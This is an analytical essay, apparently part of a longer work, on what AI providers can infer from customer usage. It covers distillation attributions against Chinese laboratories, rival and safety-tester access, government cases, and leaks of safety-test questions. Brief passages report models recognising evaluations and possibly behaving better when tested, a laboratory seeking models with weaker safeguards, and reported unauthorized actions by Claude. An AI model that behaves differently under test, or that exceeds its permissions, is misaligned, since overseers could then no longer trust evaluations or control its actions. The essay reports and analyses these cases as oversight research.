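In both Clio and Urania, a model reads each conversation and records what it was about before any clustering. A provider that kept these records together with the account numbers could list everything a customer had worked on in a given month. Clio can also run on a selected part of the traffic. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and ran Clio on those alone. Selecting conversations by account would be technically easier, since it requires no judgement about their content.

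Anthropic turns off several of the research protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. The table shows the rules as Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024.

| | Research | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Clio drops them | Clio keeps them |
| Final check for private details | Yes | No |
| Link from results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and the public after release | A small number of authorised staff |
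| API customers | Excluded from published results | Some included |

Rules about grouping and access are therefore the main barrier between research on a population and an investigation of one customer. An Anthropic employee curious about the retailer would need access that few colleagues have, and in 2024 the company said it took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's results alone. However, when a research study finds a cluster of conversations that break its usage rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team, which can then investigate. Providers also investigate named actors by other means.

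Customers cannot check most of this. The Imperial team examined published summaries, and OpenAI and Google use differential privacy to limit what outsiders can learn from the statistics they release. Neither differential privacy nor the Imperial team's work restricts what a provider can do with the original conversations.

A study of one customer would also be less reliable. If a model misreads 4% of conversations, a chart of what a million people do may change little. In a study of a single company, the misread conversation could be the one that seems to reveal a takeover. The omissions the human reviewers found would matter more too, because a summary of a long conversation about office leases might leave out the one question about buying a competitor.

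Population research could make up for some of this by showing how common a request is among similar firms. The provider needs to know this before it can judge what the request suggests about a customer's intentions. The figure would have to come from business customers' traffic, which the published studies of conversations leave out.

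## Cases involving rival laboratories and safety testers

In 2026 Anthropic named seven rival Chinese laboratories that it accuses of copying its models, and explained what it thought most of them were building. These are the most detailed public examples of a provider inferring an organisation's plans from its usage.

The accusation is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. The company also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

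### From repeated prompts to a named laboratory

The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three laboratories: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

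Anthropic's inference started with repetition. Its example is a prompt with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times in total, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because an insurer that runs every claim through the same instructions would also send tens of thousands of similar prompts.

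In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts. This coordination made it less likely that the customer was an insurer, because an insurer would normally use one company account. But a reseller that spreads many customers' requests over a pool of accounts could also look coordinated, even if none of those customers was training a model.

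Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to link coordinated groups to named laboratories. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions but didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't tell whether a match rests on something close to conclusive, like a work email address, or something weak, like a common surname.

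Finally, Anthropic inferred the laboratory's purpose from the content of the requests. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns to favour answers that score well. The accounts also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought was "likely" meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

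A laboratory that only wanted to measure its progress might plausibly also have Claude grade its model's answers. Grading 1,000 answers from each of 150 versions of the model would take 150,000 exchanges, which is DeepSeek's total. Training and measurement differ mainly in what the laboratory does with the grades, which the provider doesn't see. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which is harder to explain as measurement.

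### MiniMax's roadmap and its change of model

Anthropic inferred the most about MiniMax. It detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The requests focused on agentic coding and tool use, and Anthropic confirmed that their timing matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

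The roadmap gives only modest support for the conclusion that this was MiniMax. Suppose a laboratory launches a model every three months, and a burst of traffic counts as a match if it falls in the month before a launch. An unrelated burst would then match about a third of the time, so even if every real campaign matched, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. The case for MiniMax therefore rests mainly on the metadata and infrastructure.

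The roadmap had already made public that MiniMax intended to release a model. From its logs, Anthropic also learned which abilities MiniMax was apparently trying to improve and when it was collecting the data, both of which would be useful to a competitor.

The quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that someone at MiniMax was watching for releases and could still use new data. Most businesses test a new model for a while before moving half their work to it. But some software switches to the newest model automatically, and Anthropic didn't report how many ordinary customers moved as fast.

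The demonstration would have been stronger if Anthropic had given a third party a sealed description of the coming model before the launch. Outsiders could then have compared that description with what MiniMax released. Anthropic published its account only after the launch, when it was easier to see which parts of the traffic had mattered.

### The attributions of September 2026

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven laboratories, including the three from February.

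| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Purpose that Anthropic inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May–July | Training its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning; research on model design |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May–July | Collecting training data, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Collecting training data, partly from its own customers' requests |
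| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Cleaning training data; improving its models' hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Improving training data for future models |
| SenseTime | No figure | Training on conversations with Claude, some bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | No figure | Collecting other people's conversations through a resale service |

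The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The September total exceeds the June one by about 122 million exchanges, although it leaves out April. Anthropic reports that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the difference equals about 41 days of traffic at that rate. Either Alibaba stayed close to its peak for six weeks, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had not counted in June. The second would be normal for an investigation, but the published totals would then depend on which traffic Anthropic counts as part of a campaign.

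Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories bought access from the same resellers. Anthropic therefore has to separate the requests in a shared account by laboratory.

Much of the September evidence required little inference, because the laboratories' staff had put their work into their prompts, and a provider asked to debug a training program can read what the program does. SenseTime used Claude to write distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its models practise tasks.

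Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to collect data on hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Nobody could infer that motive from the volume and timing of requests. Anthropic presumably read it in the employees' requests or code, which shows how much more text can reveal than a usage pattern. Anthropic also learned this way what one competitor was doing with another competitor's model.

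Another inference about motive is weaker. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, extended it, and began sending its users' sessions to Claude in bulk just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have launched the trial to collect those sessions. But companies run free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have decided to reuse the sessions only after it had them. The timing fits both explanations about equally well.

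According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a resale service through a company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. That may be right, but a reseller that only wanted to make money might offer the same models, since customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and need a reseller only for the American ones. The hidden ownership somewhat supports Anthropic's reading, but a company could have other reasons to hide a business that breaks a supplier's terms.

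The September account also describes how a provider can see the plans of organisations that never chose to deal with it. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not inform those customers. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An employee of a Chinese technology company submitted internal documents setting out the structure and strategic objectives of the company's main AI programme, thinking they were going to DeepSeek. Anthropic received the documents, which the company could not have learned from reading DeepSeek's terms.

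### What the accused companies and others replied

The three laboratories named in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

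*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, but that he presented no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 contained Fable's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside experts also objected to the lack of evidence.

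If Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable, Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable was important to most of K3's training. They don't rule out a small amount of Fable data in the last stage, when developers adjust a nearly finished model. Anthropic's September account doesn't settle whether K3's training used any, because it describes Moonshot's requests as going overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, an older line of models, and the attempt on Fable that it recounts in detail is Zhipu's.

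According to Caixin Global (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA nevertheless repeated the Fable accusation in a joint report, alleging that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data to train K3. The agencies accused six Chinese companies in all: StepFun and five that are on Anthropic's September list. Anthropic's list also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not accuse.

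China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry cited the short gap between the releases and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It gave no evidence for that claim and didn't address the account-level findings Anthropic had published in February.

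Other critics doubted that the campaigns mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert noted that DeepSeek's recorded use was quite small, and that nobody knows how much other use went unrecorded. He added in *How distillation is used today* that a laboratory can include Claude in its training process without gaining much from it. Anthropic replies that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but it gives no figures. Even with logs of what a rival took, a provider can't tell how much the rival's model improved.

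### How far outsiders can check the attributions

Anthropic holds the logs and has an interest in what people conclude from them. In its February account, it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the claims met notable scepticism, partly because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its own use of pirated books. That history bears on Anthropic's standing to complain but has little to do with whether the attributions are correct.

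A lawsuit would give the accused companies a chance to challenge the evidence, but Lichtenberg found that Anthropic had announced none in February. A compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies preferred lobbying because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Huxiu's commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), whose title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically foolish, argues that evidence sent to Congress can do commercial damage without being tested in court. It also complains that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, opening accounts under false identities and secretly forwarding users' requests. The complaint is fair because each needs different proof. Account records, for example, might establish the false identities without showing that anyone trained a model.

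Some outside evidence supports these accusations. OpenAI made its own accusation against DeepSeek in a February letter to the House of Representatives, and Anthropic mentions partners who saw the same actors. Okta, a company that sells login software, found several services reselling access to Claude at a large discount, two of which exposed user counts of under 1,000 each. Okta's findings confirm that a resale market exists and that resellers can read their customers' prompts, but they don't connect the market to any laboratory. The agencies' report would be the best corroboration if it drew on separate intelligence, but it adds little new evidence if the agencies mainly used what Anthropic and OpenAI gave them.

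Most of the named laboratories probably did send Claude large numbers of requests that broke its terms. Anthropic has given names, dates, volumes and methods that the companies could dispute in detail, but the public replies have mostly attacked its motives or the White House's claim about Fable. Inferences about why each laboratory did it are less certain, except where its staff wrote down the reason.

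Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for its attributions, the number of suspicious groups of accounts it investigated and cleared, or how often it changed its mind about who was behind one. It could let an outside auditor select 100 groups of accounts, some that Anthropic had attributed to laboratories and some that belonged to ordinary resellers. The auditor would then have a second team attribute them without seeing the first team's conclusions. Agreement between the teams would be reasonable evidence that the method works, and the test wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything that helps people evade detection.

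### OpenAI's access to Claude

In a dispute in August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. The two companies roughly agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed on why. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report on the reasons for the withdrawal, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and responses to dangerous subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

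Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* explains that the terms prohibit using Claude to build a competing product, which includes training a competing model. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, answered that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety is standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed on that point and promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

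The disagreement was about whether OpenAI's comparisons counted as evaluation or product development, and the requests might look identical in either case. Suppose OpenAI gave Claude and its own model 500 coding problems, and Claude solved 40 that the other model didn't. That would be benchmarking, but if OpenAI's engineers then spent a month improving their model on similar problems, the test would also have been part of building a competing product. Anthropic's logs would contain the problems and Claude's answers, but no record of how OpenAI used the results.

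If OpenAI's programmers used Claude as a coding tool for their own products, the logs would contain the code, and Anthropic could have worked out from it what the code was for. Neither company published any logs, so the public record contains only two statements about why OpenAI used Claude and no figure for how much.

The test categories alone would have been informative. A provider that sees a rival compare their two models on self-harm and defamation learns which safety problems the rival is working on shortly before a launch, whether or not the evaluation is honest.

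### The joint evaluation

Around the same time, the two companies were completing a test of each other's models by agreement. According to Fortune (2026), they have sometimes evaluated each other's models before release, but this test, published in late August 2025, covered models that were already public. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

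Anthropic looked at behaviour such as flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI looked at issues such as resistance to manipulation and invented facts. OpenAI's testers found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the withdrawal of access was unrelated to the joint exercise.

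Because the companies had agreed to the testing, each provider knew who was sending the requests and why, and wouldn't mistake a series of dangerous questions for an attack. But each could still see which failures its competitor's safety team considered worth looking for, and how the team looked for them. This mattered little here because both companies published their findings, though it would matter more to a team that wanted to reuse its tests the next year.

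### What test questions give away

A safety test is an unusual customer request because its value often depends on the provider not having seen it. If questions from a test of ability enter a model's training data, the model may answer them correctly without having the ability they were meant to measure. A developer that has seen a safety test could train the model to refuse those exact questions while it still answers similar ones.

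The questions also show what the tester fears. A biosecurity team that asks 300 questions about one step in modifying one family of viruses reveals to the provider which step it considers the bottleneck. If the team works for a government, that judgement may be secret.

Retention terms make this worse for safety testers than for ordinary customers. Misuse classifiers are built to flag questions about weapons, and Anthropic can keep flagged text much longer than other prompts. Unless the tester has negotiated an exception, the provider may keep the most sensitive part of the test the longest. The standard business terms rule out training on it, but the tester has to trust the provider to comply. A developer could also use the questions without training on them, for instance by having staff read them and write similar ones.

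Anthropic acknowledges that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both harmful and beneficial uses. Testers who don't announce a test may therefore look like attackers and lose their accounts, but announcing it gives the provider a chance to prepare.

### Keeping a test from the provider

ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models with abstract puzzles, limits the exposure of its puzzles by dividing them into sets. Its ARC-AGI-2 test, released in 2025, has public puzzles for practice, 120 "semi-private" ones for commercial models that run on a provider's servers, and 120 private ones for a contest. Contestants hand over their software, which runs without an internet connection, so the private puzzles never leave the organisers' control. The semi-private puzzles are more exposed, because every puzzle that ARC Prize sends to a commercial model passes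 through that company's machines.

The arrangement limits the damage from a leak but can't fully detect one. Closed commercial models don't run on the private puzzles, so ARC Prize has no untouched set to check a suspiciously high semi-private score against. It can write new puzzles, but that takes time and money, and it then has to make sure they are as hard as the old ones.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and in January 2025 confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had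 verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The December result came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the difference isn't good evidence that OpenAI cheated. But nobody outside OpenAI could rule out cheating from the scores alone, which is why the access mattered even if OpenAI kept its promise. A held-out set is the right remedy if it is large enough. With 50 problems, a model whose true success rate is 25% would often score between 13% and 37% by chance, so only a large gap between the exposed and held-out problems would be detectable.

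A government tester may be unable to show the provider its questions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Claude's nuclear knowledge since 2024. When it helped Anthropic build a classifier for dangerous nuclear conversations, it supplied a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on artificial conversations it had written, and sent the agency the results. The agency kept its classified knowledge to itself, but even a cleaned-up list of warning signs indicates what its experts worry about.

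Secure hardware could in principle let a tester evaluate a model without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the tester. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The test ran inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep its operator from reading the data inside, and both sides received only the agreed results. The pilot used a small public model and harmless questions as stand-ins, so it showed that the procedure can work but not that it is practical for a frontier model. The developer also has to agree to take part, and it has less reason to agree when it expects its model to perform badly.

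Outside testers' dependence on the provider's consent is a more basic problem than secrecy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also briefly paused its own evaluations. The company's stated reason, safety, is sensible, but outside testers could not continue without its consent.

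### Could a provider recognise a tester and treat it differently?

A provider could usually recognise a safety tester easily. Most testers use a named account and tell the provider what they are doing. To identify the others, a provider could use the methods that led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Test traffic is also distinctive. It consists of thousands of separate questions in a fixed format, often repeated and with no follow-up, and looks rather like the start of a distillation campaign.

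Models themselves can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and human raters scored 0.92. A model that behaves better when it notices a test can mislead the tester without the provider deciding to do so.

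It is technically simple for a provider to treat a recognised customer differently, and the September attributions contain an example. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain outside coding tools, tagged the users of those tools, and passed some of their requests to Claude Opus. DeepSeek apparently wanted to collect training data, but anyone who used one of those tools to test its coding ability in July may have been testing Claude's instead. Moonshot's relaying could have distorted tests of Kimi in the same way. Okta warns that resellers may do the opposite, advertising a leading model and delivering a cheaper one.

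In one case, the developer knew exactly who was testing its model. In April 2025, Meta gave LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had described the entry as experimental, though many readers missed this, and the test measured popularity rather than safety.

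None of these cases shows a provider secretly identifying an independent safety tester and giving it a better-behaved model. Providers have the means to do this, and they have a motive when a bad result could delay a release. But many employees would have to know about the scheme, and discovery would ruin the provider's credibility with regulators. Volkswagen faced the same risks, yet for years it programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Researchers eventually caught it by measuring exhaust on the road.

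Safety testers could do something similar. Suppose a tester draws two random samples of 1,000 dangerous questions from the same pool, then sends one from its known account and the other through an ordinary customer that has agreed to help. If the model refuses 30% of the tester's questions and 20% of the customer's, the difference is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The tester would still have to rule out innocent causes, such as different default safeguards on the two accounts. The two samples should also have no questions in common, because a provider that has seen the first thousand could recognise them when another account sends them.

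## Cases involving governments

Government use of AI models can range from a police officer typing internal reports into a consumer chatbot to an army running a model on a network its developer can't access. In the first case below, OpenAI could read everything a user typed. In the second, Microsoft reviewed only its own business records. Anthropic saw almost nothing of how the US military used Claude, and OpenAI then negotiated a partial view of similar military work.

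### A refused plan and a later status report

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user was associated with Chinese law enforcement.

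The user's six-part plan was to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct attention to US tariffs, and post favourable comments about Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians.

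ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped asking but returned at the end of October to have it polish a status report on an operation against Takaichi. The report covered all of the plan's six themes except Inner Mongolia, so OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI had to infer very little up to this point, because the user had stated the intention and, about two weeks later, the claimed result. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI would have known about the plan but not whether anyone had carried it out. Providers are often in that position after refusing a request, because the customer can take the task to another model.

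### Checking the report against posts online

According to the status report, the operation had launched several hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about US tariffs, both themes in the plan. In November, the same memes appeared with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel created on October 27 used both versions on copies of one video.

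An unusual phrase from the status report is strong evidence that the operation is real if new accounts post it alongside the planned accusations in the same few weeks. Suppose an analyst at first thought the report was equally likely to describe a real operation or an invented one. OpenAI might find such posts half the time if the operation was real, and one time in a thousand if it was invented. Finding them would then have a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the probability of a real operation from 50% to 99.8%.

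The user probably wasn't taking credit for somebody else's posts, because hardly anyone saw them. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, most of the posts on X had no reactions, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user had also described the campaign's themes in mid-October, before most of the accounts existed.

The same user had ChatGPT edit reports on many other operations, mainly against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI could match some of the reports' claims to public evidence.

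| What the user's prompts claimed | What OpenAI found elsewhere | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" published personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 | Whether the user's own unit ran it |
| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on fake obituaries and gravestones, and an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee | Who did it, since anyone could have read the 2023 report |
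| Operators opened Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day | Who opened them |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No match | Whether it happened |
| One province had 300 people doing this work, and other provinces had similar teams | No direct evidence | The number of staff and how far the effort extended |

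One X account connected two of the campaigns. It posted the hashtag against Takaichi five times in November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January attacking Li Ying, a well-known dissident, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports named both as targets.

### From one user to a national strategy

OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was carrying out a well-resourced strategy of what the user called "cyber special operations", with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This is a much larger claim than the one about Takaichi, and it depends heavily on one person's documents.

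The user's status reports seem fairly credible about the unit's own work. People who write such reports have reason to exaggerate, but someone inventing successes would probably have chosen better numbers. The unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. Platforms closed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days. The reports are weaker evidence about other provinces, which the user may have known about only from colleagues.

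Earlier investigations support part of OpenAI's conclusion. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, and Meta linked a large network of such accounts to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Chinese police therefore probably run campaigns of this kind. The evidence for a coordinated national programme of the size OpenAI describes is weaker.

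OpenAI also didn't explain how it knew that the user was associated with law enforcement. If it relied on what the user wrote, the identification and the claims about police operations come from the same source, so neither confirms the other.

The user's reports described teams using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with models run on their own machines, such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not see any of that work and learned of it only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT. When OpenAI banned the account, it lost that source of information.

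A June case shows how much the status reports had helped. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that produced comments and cartoons criticising US tariffs. The users asked for assessments of protests, crowd movements in Shanghai and incidents involving police, in language typical of China's public security system. One user called the social media accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated fake commenters. OpenAI could read all of this but could not establish which institution the users worked for.

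Police vocabulary alone doesn't show that a user works for the police, because a contractor would use the same words when writing for a police client. In another case in the June report, OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It also couldn't determine why either group used an American model when Chinese operators mostly seemed to prefer local ones.

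OpenAI had a stake in the tariff case because it linked those accounts to others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of the posts making that claim seemed to contain text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the link on public behaviour, such as accounts from both groups reposting or quoting the same material. Outsiders can check that evidence more easily than evidence from OpenAI's logs, although X has suspended some of the accounts.

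### Microsoft and the Israeli defence unit

In September 2025, Microsoft shut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees how the company had reached that decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He stressed that nobody had looked at the ministry's content during the review.

Microsoft started the review after *The Guardian* published an article on August 6. Its sources alleged that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such surveillance. The company examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that supported "elements" of the article. Smith cited the ministry's consumption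 of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services as examples.

Drawing inferences from a storage bill resembles traffic analysis, because the bill shows how much data a customer keeps but not what it contains. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, could hold about 8 billion minutes of phone calls at 16 kilobits a second or about 27 million minutes of drone video at 5 megabits a second. An army has uses for both, so a large bill does little to distinguish an archive of intercepted calls from ordinary military data.

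The newspaper's allegation made the records far more useful. Once Microsoft knew which unit was allegedly storing data and what the data was, its staff could check whether the unit had bought roughly the right amount of storage, in the right place and at the right time. A mismatch would have been strong evidence against the allegation, while a match supports it only to the extent that other explanations for the storage seem unlikely. If Microsoft had searched all its customers for large storage bills, it would have found mostly film studios, banks and hospitals.

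Some of the records may also have been more informative than the bills. Microsoft's employees presumably discussed the work when they sold and supported these services, and a sales email that mentions audio files reveals more than any storage total. Smith didn't say whether the review found such messages. A provider's promise not to read stored content doesn't cover what a government customer's staff tell the provider's engineers.

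Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He was describing a promise, which doesn't show that Microsoft was technically unable to read the data.

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions and continued its review, but it didn't announce that it had proved mass surveillance. It left its cybersecurity work in Israel in place. A company can reasonably withdraw a service on weaker evidence than it would need for a public accusation, but the customer may lose the service whether or not the company accuses it of anything.

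### Claude on classified US networks

Anthropic could see even less of what the US military did with Claude. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time.

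*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts about the technical arrangements. Once Anthropic had supplied a model to the department or a main contractor, it had no access to the model and could not change it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a safeguard that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the safeguard couldn't block anything.

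Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical way to enforce either ban. If an analyst had used Claude to monitor thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

These facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, who had an interest in showing that the company couldn't interfere with military operations. But the government, which controlled the systems and had strong reason to contradict the statements, offered no evidence that they were wrong. The statements are therefore unusually good evidence of what a provider can't see, though only under this arrangement.

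### The disputed question to Palantir

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, two sources said the military had used Claude during the operation itself. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that the military used Claude through Palantir, a software company with large military contracts.

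The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which suggested that "they might not approve if it was". Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department. It also denied discussing them with Palantir or other partners, apart from routine technical conversations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the denial when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the matter with him in February.

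*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports an account of the episode by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had worried that the software might stop working or refuse a request during the next such operation and put troops at risk. Hegseth and other leaders then realised how dependent they were on one supplier.

The court record doesn't settle who is right. Michael, in a sworn statement, attributed the question to an unnamed Anthropic executive. Lin noted in an order that the record doesn't show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department, before it took action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. But news reports that Anthropic itself submitted to an appeals court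 said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

If the executive did ask whether Claude was used, this supports Anthropic's claim that it couldn't see the department's requests, since a provider with access to the logs would have had less need to ask. The Pentagon was also inferring Anthropic's intentions from weak evidence, because a company might ask this question if it planned to withdraw its model, expected calls from journalists, or wanted to check that its software had worked.

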